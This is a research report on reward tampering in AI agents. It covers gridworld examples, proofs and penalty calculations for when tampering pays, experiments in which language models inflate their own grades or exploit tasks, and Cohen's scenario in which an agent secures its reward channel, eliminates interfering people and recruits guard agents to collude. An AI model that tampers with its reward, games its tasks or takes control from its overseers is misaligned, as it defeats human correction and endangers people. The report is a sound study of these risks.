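# Reward tampering and the stability of objectives that humans control

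## How people control an agent's objective, and what instability would mean

Reward tampering is interference by an AI agent with the process that produces its own reward. People train many agents by giving them a number to raise, such as a game score, the share of tests that a piece of software passes, or a rating from a human reader. The agent's controllers are the people or organisation that set this number, measure it and can change it. The number comes from a computer program or a person's judgement, and an agent that can act on the world may be able to interfere with either. Researchers have long asked whether controllers can keep control of the number as agents grow more capable, or whether a capable enough agent would score higher by altering the number or its inputs, or by influencing the people who set or measure it.

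### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does rather than showing it correct answers to copy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that, at each step, receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. Its policy is the rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into probabilities for the next action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training the agent means adjusting that network.

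The reward is a single number that tells the training procedure how well things are going. A toy world from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this concrete. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A standard agent picks its actions so as to make the expected sum of these rewards as large as possible over an episode. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward: a whole game, say, or one attempt at a coding task. (Where the reward arrives in instalments, as on the grid, the total is what counts.)

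An untrained policy acts more or less at random. The agent runs through many episodes, and after each batch the training procedure reinforces the actions that preceded high reward, making them more probable and the others less so. The procedure uses only the reward number, so if a bug in the scoring program awards points, training strengthens whatever behaviour triggered the bug exactly as it would strengthen skilled behaviour. Training also doesn't settle which aim the finished agent has, since more than one aim can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

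### The chain behind the number

Several steps separate what a controller wants from a change to the network. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example, and the same robot can illustrate all of these steps.

| Link | In the robot's case | How an agent could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller wants | An office free of mess | Change what people want or will put up with |
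| Feedback | Staff mark pictures of rooms as clean or dirty | Mislead or pressure the staff, or corrupt their marks |
| Reward function | A program, fitted to those marks, that scores a room | Rewrite the program |
| Inputs to the function | Images from the robot's camera | Block the camera, or cover the mess |
| Number produced | A score in a computer's memory | Overwrite the score |
| Update to the agent | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | Prevent the update, or steer it |

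A reward model, as in the third row, is a reward function that a program learns from human feedback. Leike and colleagues proposed training agents with reward models on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily reduce to a formula, with people giving feedback while the agent learns. The parts they list as vulnerable cover the middle of the table: the feedback, the observations that the reward model uses, the code, and the register that holds the result. The top row is the hardest to guard or even to define. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and earns reward for satisfied users. It can increase that reward by giving good directions, but also by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

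Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward a controller intends from the reward that training actually produces. In a simplified version of their notation, the intended reward is R(s, w), where s is the state of the world and w stands for the reward function settings that the controller really wants. The implemented reward is R(s, c), where c stands for the settings in force at that moment. The two can differ because the controller chose c badly, in which case an agent can exploit the mistake without tampering with anything, or because the agent's own earlier actions changed c. A real reward function also receives only a record of s, so an agent may falsify the record and leave the settings alone.

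### The button and the editable goal

Controlling an agent's objective can mean controlling the thing the agent wants. *Reward button alignment*, an essay on hypothetical human-level AI, describes the simplest case. The designers wire the agent's reward to a physical button on a wall, and the agent learns to want a person to press it, much as an animal comes to want a drug after a few doses. The person then offers a press in exchange for work, such as a finished app or a better solar cell. The agent's objective never changes. It always wants presses, and the person decides when they come. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) distinguish this set-up, in which a person hands out reward directly, from those that use a reward function that programmers write in advance or one that the agent learns through interaction.

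The essay calls its own plan terrible. The agent works for button presses until it can manipulate the person or seize the button. It then has reason to do so, and to keep people from taking the button back. The essay also distinguishes wanting someone to press the button from wanting reward itself. Eating leads to reward in the brain, for example, but a hungry animal wants food. An agent could therefore fight for control of the button without having any concept of its own reward signal.

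Alternatively, people may control the content of the goal. The agent pursues its current objective, and the controller can rewrite that objective. An agent that accepts this is usually called "corrigible", meaning able to be corrected. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* traces the idea to a 2014 proposal that researchers look for ways to make highly capable AIs help their programmers, and not hinder them, even while the AIs' goals are still imperfect. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines the aim more exactly as turning any goal into one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, without making the agent worse at pursuing the original goal while nobody asks for an update.

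A second version of the grid world shows how an editable goal can fail. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks over a square that represents the user, the settings switch to diamonds, as the controller intended. Other squares let the agent change the settings itself. The agent can keep its mistaken objective by walking around the user, and Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering, just as they do using the settings squares. When the controller uses a button, the agent can gain by taking control of it, but an agent with an editable goal may gain just by keeping the controller from editing that goal.

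Either kind of objective is stable if the agent's best way to satisfy it leaves the controller in control of it, and if this remains true as the agent becomes more capable. For the button, this means that doing the requested work remains the best way to get presses, even for an agent that could take the button or deceive or threaten the person controlling it. For the editable goal, the agent must have nothing to gain by blocking an edit, provoking one or influencing its content. Good behaviour from an agent too weak to reach the button is no evidence of stability. A stable objective can still be a bad one, since a controller can keep full control of a number that measures the wrong thing.

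The literature has no settled name for an agent taking over the power to decide its own objective, so this report uses the term "goal capture". The term covers an agent that blocks or steers edits to its goal. It also covers an agent that began by working for presses and ended up in the controller's place, deciding for itself what earns a press. Forging a single press is tampering, but it isn't goal capture.

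### Exploiting the score and altering it

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a badly chosen score comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people think is about finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

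This is specification gaming because the agent exploited a flaw in what the score measured without tampering with the scoring. It earned its points under the rules of the game. The objective was stable but wrong, and the researchers could have fixed it by choosing a better score.

Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. Leike and colleagues observe that an agent could in theory tamper with its reward by using the bug to write itself a higher score. A better rule for awarding points would not help, because the rule would no longer determine the score. Leike and colleagues conclude that reward gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, while tampering may call for stronger protection of the hardware and software that run the model and of the feedback that trains it.

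The line between the two is less sharp than the examples suggest. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as breaking a condition that the controller was relying on, such as that nobody rewrites the code. Someone therefore has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the controller took for granted, because a list of states and actions isn't enough to determine whether an agent has tampered. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator believed it had succeeded. They classify this as inaccurate feedback leading to a faulty reward model, but one could equally say that the agent tampered with the feedback.

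Authors also use the terms differently. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" as the broad term and "wireheading" for cases where an agent tampers with the physical implementation of its reward. Leike and colleagues also use "reward hacking" as the broad term, but divide it into "reward gaming" and "reward tampering". Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" as the broad term and list tampering as one of the challenges within it, whereas Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude gaming. Below, "reward hacking" means getting a high implemented reward without the intended result, and specification gaming and reward tampering are separate forms of it.

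### Rats, delusion boxes and cleaning robots

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments on animals. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electric current to certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to *James Olds* (1999), a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, the discovery began when an experimenter used a hand-held button to give brief shocks to a rat in an open enclosure. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. In the experiments that followed, the rat could give itself the shocks.

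*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a small box with a pedal that sent current through electrodes in a rat's brain for up to half a second per press. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and at most five times an hour after that. With current at the most effective sites, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet more painfully than rats would bear for food after 24 hours without eating. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

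Later retellings tend to oversimplify these results. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but Olds himself recorded that animal sleeping, and rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down greatly when they had access all day. The experimenters also built the shortcut and put it under the rats' feet, so the rats did not find it unaided. The narrower finding that carries over to machines is that an animal with direct access to its reward may work for that access and put up with a good deal to keep it. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy borrowed the idea from neuroscience and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

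*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks which idealised agents would use a "delusion box", an imagined device that runs any program the agent chooses on incoming observations before the agent receives them. An agent whose reward arrives as part of its observations will use the box if it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it could expect from working without the box if the box exists. Using the box to display a constant reward of 1 has an expected value of at least p. Working without it has an expected value of at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore does better using the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, it will use the box by the time p passes two-thirds.

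An agent built to reach a goal, where the test of success depends only on its observations, also uses the box, because it can produce observations that pass the test sooner than it can achieve the goal. An agent built to predict its inputs uses the box to feed itself something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent stays out, because it would learn nothing there about the outside world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and can still receive information about the world. This matters in the second half of their paper, where the environment can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and it only has to keep it there.

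These arguments concern ideal agents with unlimited computation, and they assume that the agent has already learned that a box probably exists. Amodei and colleagues took a more practical approach, naming reward hacking as one of five practical research problems in AI accidents. In their example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning might make messes to clean up. They traced tampering to what they called environmental embedding. Even an abstract quantity like the score in a board game has to be computed by something physical, which an agent with wide enough powers could tamper with. They were most concerned about arrangements with a person in the reward loop, because the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They also asked for experiments with more realistic delusion boxes, since earlier work had been mainly theoretical.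 Five years later, Everitt and colleagues still judged that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but cases since recorded in language models have made that judgement out of date.

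## When altering the score pays more than doing the task

An agent that can reach its own scoring system benefits from tampering with it only under certain conditions. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. A causal diagram can sometimes show that one of these conditions fails. Showing that tampering yields more reward than doing the task also requires numbers, such as how often tampering succeeds and how much reward the agent could get from the task.

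### Drawing the routes to reward

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to suit its posts to the user's interests, not to polarise the user so that clicks become easier to predict. But the posts affect clicks partly by changing the user's opinions, so changing those opinions is a possible means of earning reward. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect clicks, but the system cannot change those because they came before the posts.

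Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The formal definition imagines that the agent could choose its decision's effect on X separately from the decision's other effects. If that choice would affect the expected reward under every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. This definition excludes mere side effects. For example, a delivery robot may wear down the carpet on every efficient route, but it has no incentive to do so because the wear doesn't affect its reward.

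*Agent Incentives* proves the rule in both directions. If no path runs through X, the agent has no incentive to control X, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If a path does run through X, some set of probabilities and rewards would create an incentive, but the real ones may not. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state has no reason to rewrite it, even though a path runs through the function's settings. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and a diagram with a missing arrow can wrongly rule one out.

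The rule excludes very little in ordinary reinforcement learning. *MONA* (2025) applies it to an agent that acts over many steps, where each action affects all the states that follow. Paths then run through every later state and reward, so the agent may have an incentive to control all of them. Much of this control is harmless. For example, a cleaning robot is supposed to control the state of the floor. To find the tampering, one has to draw the reward function's settings as a separate circle from the rest of the world.

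### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

Everitt and colleagues do this for the second version of their grid world, where the reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. The grid holds one diamond, two rocks, a wall, a goal area, a square for the user and two settings squares. One setting applies to rocks and the other to diamonds. Each is either −1 or +1, and it flips when the agent stands on its square. A visit to the user sets rocks to −1 and diamonds to +1. The reward at each step is

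reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in goal area).

The diagram now has two kinds of path from an action to a later reward. One runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and the controller wants the agent to use it. The other runs through the settings. The diagram doesn't show which kind gives the agent more reward, but this is easy to calculate on such a small grid. The table gives the reward at each step once the agent has finished moving things.

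| What the agent does | Rock setting | Diamond setting | Reward it receives | Reward the controller intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then fetches the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and fetches both rocks | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both switches to +1 and fetches everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

The optimal standard agent sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. Setting the switches takes a few extra steps, which might not be worthwhile in a very short episode, but the agent then receives the higher reward at every remaining step. Oddly, by the controller's own measure this agent does less damage than one that only avoids the correction, because it at least delivers the diamond.

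That result concerns the best possible policy. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, also trained agents, using a variant of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Words on the grid describe the rules, and the agent can change the rules by pushing the words. The grid initially rewards diamonds but contains more rocks, so the plan that earns the most reward is to push the reward word first and then gather rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than an agent redesigned to leave the word alone, but did worse at gathering diamonds. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a tampering strategy that is a few moves away, but it provides little evidence about how often an agent would find one in an environment where the rules aren't laid out for it to change.

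The agent can also falsify the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a special square, it adds a fake diamond to the view, though a fifth fake clears them all. Everitt and colleagues compare this to taping a small picture to a camera lens, since the fakes move with the agent. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Its tampering changes how the view relates to the world, which changes the view and therefore the reward.

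An agent that blinds its reward function in this way also blinds itself. It may need accurate observations to plan, so it has some reason to hold back. That reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, as when an outside grader scores a language model's work.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran language models through text versions of older safety gridworlds, including one where the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered and can make them look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward but 3.4 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. They describe gaps like this as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But the prompts didn't explain the task, and the model collected only about a quarter of the available observed reward, so it may have made the tomatoes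 look watered partly by accident.

### A tampering action that always works

The gridworld is one case in which tampering earns more reward than doing the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves a more general result. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state the agent can take a tampering action that always gives a reward of 1. Its other actions, which do the task, give an expected reward of at most r < 1. Then the best policy tampers in every state, and tampering beats any task action by at least 1 − r.

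For the proof, let γ be the agent's discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now.

1. An agent that tampers at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest reward there is.
2. An agent that does the task now receives at most r for this step. From the next step on it can receive at most the maximum, discounted once, which is γ/(1 − γ). Its total is at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
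3. Subtracting gives 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r, which is greater than zero.

At each step it spends doing the task instead of tampering, the agent gives up the difference between the maximum reward and the reward its work earns. The discount factor cancels out, so an agent that cares only about the present step has the same reason to tamper as one that plans far ahead.

This changes if tampering sacrifices reward now for more reward later. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers a single action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the agent could earn legitimately. If the action itself earns nothing, the agent loses one step's reward and more than doubles the rest. It gains whenever it values the next step at least half as much as the present one, but an agent that cares only about the present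 step has no reason to tamper. Nayebi uses this action in a proof that no single reward number can make an agent meet all five conditions in a standard set for corrigibility.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the argument informally, calling tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. The mathematics supports this, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Africa and Ting's tampering action never fails, it stays available however the controller responds, and nobody punishes the agent for using it. They also assume that no task action guarantees the full reward of 1. If one did, tampering's advantage of 1 − r would be zero.

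### Models that mark their own work

A setup in which a language model's grade for its own output is also its reward comes close to meeting all the assumptions. The model can always tamper successfully by giving itself full marks. Several training methods already use a related setup, in which a language model assesses its own output.

Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The score for a summary measured how closely its wording matched a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, the model only answered, and the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the true score. In the "selfgrade"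 condition, the reward was the model's own grade. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the self-grade set the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition both were about 0.20. Grade inflation (the average self-grade minus the average true score) reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, compared with about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. So the models already overrated their summaries, and tying the reward to the grade added roughly 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may reflect the scoring method, since a good summary can score low if its wording differs from the reference, and a model has no obvious way to predict how low.

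Inflation was much lower on the film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward when a task is ambiguous, so the model learns to take the certain reward from tampering earlier in training. That would fit the lemma, in which the advantage of tampering grows as r falls, but the explanation remains a guess because the evidence covers only three tasks.

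In the lemma, the agent has to choose between working and tampering, but in the experiment the model writes an answer and then grades it, so it can answer correctly and still inflate the grade. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, and Africa and Ting conclude that capable models may treat tampering and task learning as additive sources of reward. But in the selfgrade condition, a correct answer added nothing to the reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do much of the arithmetic and nothing in the training pushed it to stop. The experiment shows that models readily learn to use a reward channel they are given, but it doesn't test whether they would give up rewarded work to use it.

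### When tampering can fail

Most real tampering is less reliable than writing down a high grade, because an agent may not find the scoring code, may break it, or may get caught. If tampering earns 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, its expected reward is p. Tampering is then better for the agent than honest work when p exceeds r, the expected reward from honest work. An agent that can earn 0.8 honestly would expect less reward from any tampering method that works less than 80 percent of the time.

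Now suppose that T steps remain. Successful tampering earns 1 at each of them. After a failure the agent earns nothing more and also suffers a penalty c. (The letter stood for reward settings earlier, and here it is just the size of the penalty.) Honest work earns rT in total, and an attempt to tamper is worth pT − (1 − p)c. Tampering therefore pays when

p > (rT + c)/(T + c).

With ten steps left, an honest reward of 0.8 per step and a penalty of 20, the break-even probability is 28/30, or about 0.93, so the agent has to be almost sure that tampering will succeed. The table shows how this probability changes.

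| Honest reward per step | No penalty | Penalty of 20, 10 steps left | Penalty of 20, 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 0 (impossible task) | Any chance at all | 0.67 | 0.17 |

An impossible task with no penalty is the worst case for the controller, because the agent has nothing to lose and any chance of altering the score is worth taking. Such tasks also occur in practice, and agents given them appear again in the account of the July 2026 attack on a scoring system. A penalty helps, but a fixed penalty deters the agent less when more reward is still to come. With 100 steps left, the same penalty of 20 hardly deters an agent that is doing reasonably well, and an agent facing an impossible task should make any attempt that has a better than one-in-six chance of success.

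The formula also gives the minimum penalty a controller needs to deter an agent that succeeds at tampering with probability p, which is T(p − r)/(1 − p). With ten steps left and an honest reward of 0.8, that is 30 if tampering works 95 percent of the time and 190 if it works 99 percent of the time. The required penalty grows without limit as success becomes certain, and if success is certain, no penalty works, because the agent never incurs it. An arrangement that is stable for a weak agent can therefore become unstable for a strong one. But a stronger agent is usually better at the task too, which raises r, so stability depends on whether its skill at tampering gets ahead of its skill at the task.

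A failed attempt may also lose the agent much less reward than the formula assumes. If nobody notices the failure, the agent loses only one step's reward and can go back to work. Tampering then has the higher expected reward when p exceeds r/(T − r(T − 1)). For ten steps and an honest reward of 0.8, the break-even probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.29, so noticing failed attempts helps the controller considerably, even if it imposes no further punishment.

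### Harder tasks and cheating

The same reasoning applies to any shortcut that might work, including specification gaming. It implies that cheating will be more common when honest work is less likely to succeed, as several experiments with language models have found.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could reliably detect their use. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Across most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with identical exploits available in both. None of its 13 models cheated less on the hard versions. Some of the increases were tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no exploits to 1.8 percent, which on its own could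 be chance, but the pattern across all 13 models is much less likely to be chance.

Difficulty may encourage tampering in ways other than lowering the expected reward, because a harder task also takes longer and so gives an agent more time to stumble on a shortcut. Still, evidence from models' internal activity fits the idea that the expected reward matters. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracks an internal signal that corresponds to a task going badly. In a Qwen model working on coding problems with no honest solution, the signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated. A Gemma model showed a similar but weaker rise.

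Difficulty also matters during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on an easier set of problems began reward hacking about 70 training steps later on average than models trained on a harder set. The paper's proposed explanation is that easy problems produce more correct answers, so training has more honest successes to reinforce. This can happen without the model comparing the odds of honest work and hacking, because training favours honest work as long as honest work usually earns the reward.

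Roth and colleagues also varied the pressure on the models. Some prompts told a model only to win, while others promised reward for winning and punishment for losing, or said that a losing model would be replaced. This had only a marginal effect, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less under greater pressure, which surprised the researchers. A small effect roughly fits the break-even calculation. If the penalty for losing is the same whether the agent lost honestly or while trying to cheat, raising the stakes scales both sides of the comparison equally, and cheating still has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds r. The calculation does not explain why Claude and Gemini cheated less as the stakes rose. Only a penalty for the cheating itself shifts the balance. Prompts that explicitly forbade hacking did reduce it in all five models, though not to zero, but a model may obey a prohibition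 for reasons unrelated to expected reward.

### Tampering when the task pays more

The calculations so far describe what an ideal agent would do. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested learning agents in a case where an ideal agent would finish the task, and most of them did not finish it.

The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. They also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5. An agent's "drive" was the sum of the squares of its needs, which started at 0.75. The agent gained reward equal to any fall in the drive and lost reward equal to any rise, so it could gain at most 0.75 from this source in an episode. Metoyer then added a tampering action that set all three needs to zero at once.

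Tampering alone could earn at most 0.75, while on every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 1.4 by tampering once or twice and then reaching the goal, so giving up the task was never the best plan. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task reliably when the tampering action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it was not. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

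In the runs where the needs grew slowly, these agents used the tampering action on about 6 to 10 percent of steps, less often than an agent choosing among its seven actions at random, so they were not behaving like Olds's rats pressing the lever. Their behaviour stayed close to random throughout. Metoyer interprets this as a failure to learn the task rather than as learning to tamper. The needs were meant to reward progress such as picking up the key, but an agent whose needs are already at zero can earn little reward for that progress. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone, all 20 solved it when the needs were added, and only 1 of 20 solved it when the agents could reset their own needs.

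Metoyer also tested a penalty for each use of the tampering action. On a simplified grid, the ideal agent stops tampering once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. With penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the number of training runs that learned the task was 1, 3, 20 and 20 out of 20. Learning therefore recovered somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes the ideal agent's threshold, but Metoyer tested no penalties in between. Metoyer had predicted that agents would still tamper at 0.1. Seven of the 20 did so at least once per episode, but they also reached the goal. Below the threshold, the ideal agent tampered once and then went to the goal, while the trained agents kept tampering through long episodes and mostly never reached it. We therefore cannot predict a trained agent's behaviour from the best policy alone, and whether trained language models maximise reward at all is a separate question.

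## From altering the score to taking control of its source

An agent that has forced its reward to the maximum still has to keep the reward coming. If people switched the agent off, repaired the scoring program or uncovered the camera, it would lose all the reward it expected to receive afterwards. For the same reason, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaved like an agent whose only task was to survive. Several researchers have since argued that a capable enough agent would go further and take control of whatever supplies its reward, including the people who could stop the reward. Whether it would do so depends mostly on how far ahead it looks and on what it could do without being stopped or punished.

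### Two explanations for one reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from a limit on what an agent can learn about its goal. Suppose people send an agent a large reward because something in the world pleased them, and the agent has to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove it wrong.

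In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with an imaginary magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's own computation than the camera is. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, no amount of data favours either model.

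The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the number reaches it only through the camera. This test can therefore refute the box hypothesis but never the camera hypothesis. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it implies that a more careful choice of reward would have prevented it, even though the magic box already measures exactly the right thing.

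One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the correction also has to reach the agent as a signal, perhaps from a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which again fits all the data. This hypothesis is more complicated, though, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could lead an agent to disregard it.

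The same ambiguity affects agents that receive no reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve and pursues that goal. But the agent sees only a record of their actions, and those actions reliably put human-like behaviour into the record. If the agent concluded that this effect was people's goal, it would have a reason to take control of the machine that keeps the record. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely in this case to dismiss that conclusion as implausible from the start.

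### Six assumptions

Cohen's argument that this ambiguity leads to a takeover depends on six assumptions. All concern a very advanced agent, and he names exceptions to most of them.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow program that does one task well without working out what earns reward |
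| The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of finding things out | An agent built to plan differently, such as one that Cohen has designed |
| The agent doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | A chess program, for which "winning earns reward" is much simpler than any theory about computers on planet Earth |
| Experiments cost the agent little | A short-sighted agent, since a test uses up much of the time it cares about |
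| Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over, and the agent can find it | An agent that cannot affect anything outside a sealed room |
| The agent can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen considers this one clear and gives no exception |

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test, drops the box hypothesis and from then on chooses its actions according to what the camera will record. The test may not be necessary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that has no chance to tamper during training but later works out how its rewards were produced, and changes its behaviour once it has the opportunity. The paper compares this agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly that knows its own strength, it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands.

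This part of the argument depends most on the assumption about initial plausibility. Cohen defends it by arguing that an agent doing general work in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to what it already believes. That seems right for a system that can write and debug software. But an agent can understand exactly how its reward is produced without wanting the reward, and the argument also depends on the agent choosing its actions by the reward they will bring. Cohen expects this because some tasks force an agent to discover its goal as it goes. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with whatever it observes. This is a good reason for agents that are still learning their goal as they work,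 but a weaker one if training has already fixed what the agent wants.

### From a covered camera to a conflict over energy

If an agent only covered its camera, people would soon notice and switch it off. When an interviewer suggested that an agent could more easily edit its own memory than take over the world, Cohen similarly replied that setting a memory cell to the maximum is no use to an agent that someone shuts down the next day. A far-sighted agent should therefore either secure the channel against everyone or keep working, rather than tamper openly on a small scale. For this reason, Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over. The minor tampering that experimenters have seen in language models thus looks more like the behaviour of an agent that loses little when an attempt fails than an early stage of what he predicts.

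The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article about the 2022 paper, describes what securing the channel could involve. In its example, an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. The agent can always use more energy to fortify its sensors, even against a comet, but people need some of that energy to grow food. The argument depends here on the takeover assumption and the assumption about winning contests, because people would resist and the agent would have to be able to overcome them.

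The agent might not try to take all the energy. Cohen himself says that an agent almost certain of maximal reward would become wary of doing anything new, such as altering its own code, in case it went wrong. The same caution could stop it from starting a fight that added more risk than the extra energy would remove. But this offers little reassurance, because people are most likely to interfere at the outset, before the agent is close to certain.

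Cohen argues that if other advanced agents guard the first one and also work for reward, the first agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and the guards have no reason to refuse. Designers could assign one agent to thwart the other, but he expects such a contest to be unstable because a small advantage, such as being the one people trust, would tend to decide it. His argument doesn't cover guards that want something other than reward.

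### What a safer channel is worth

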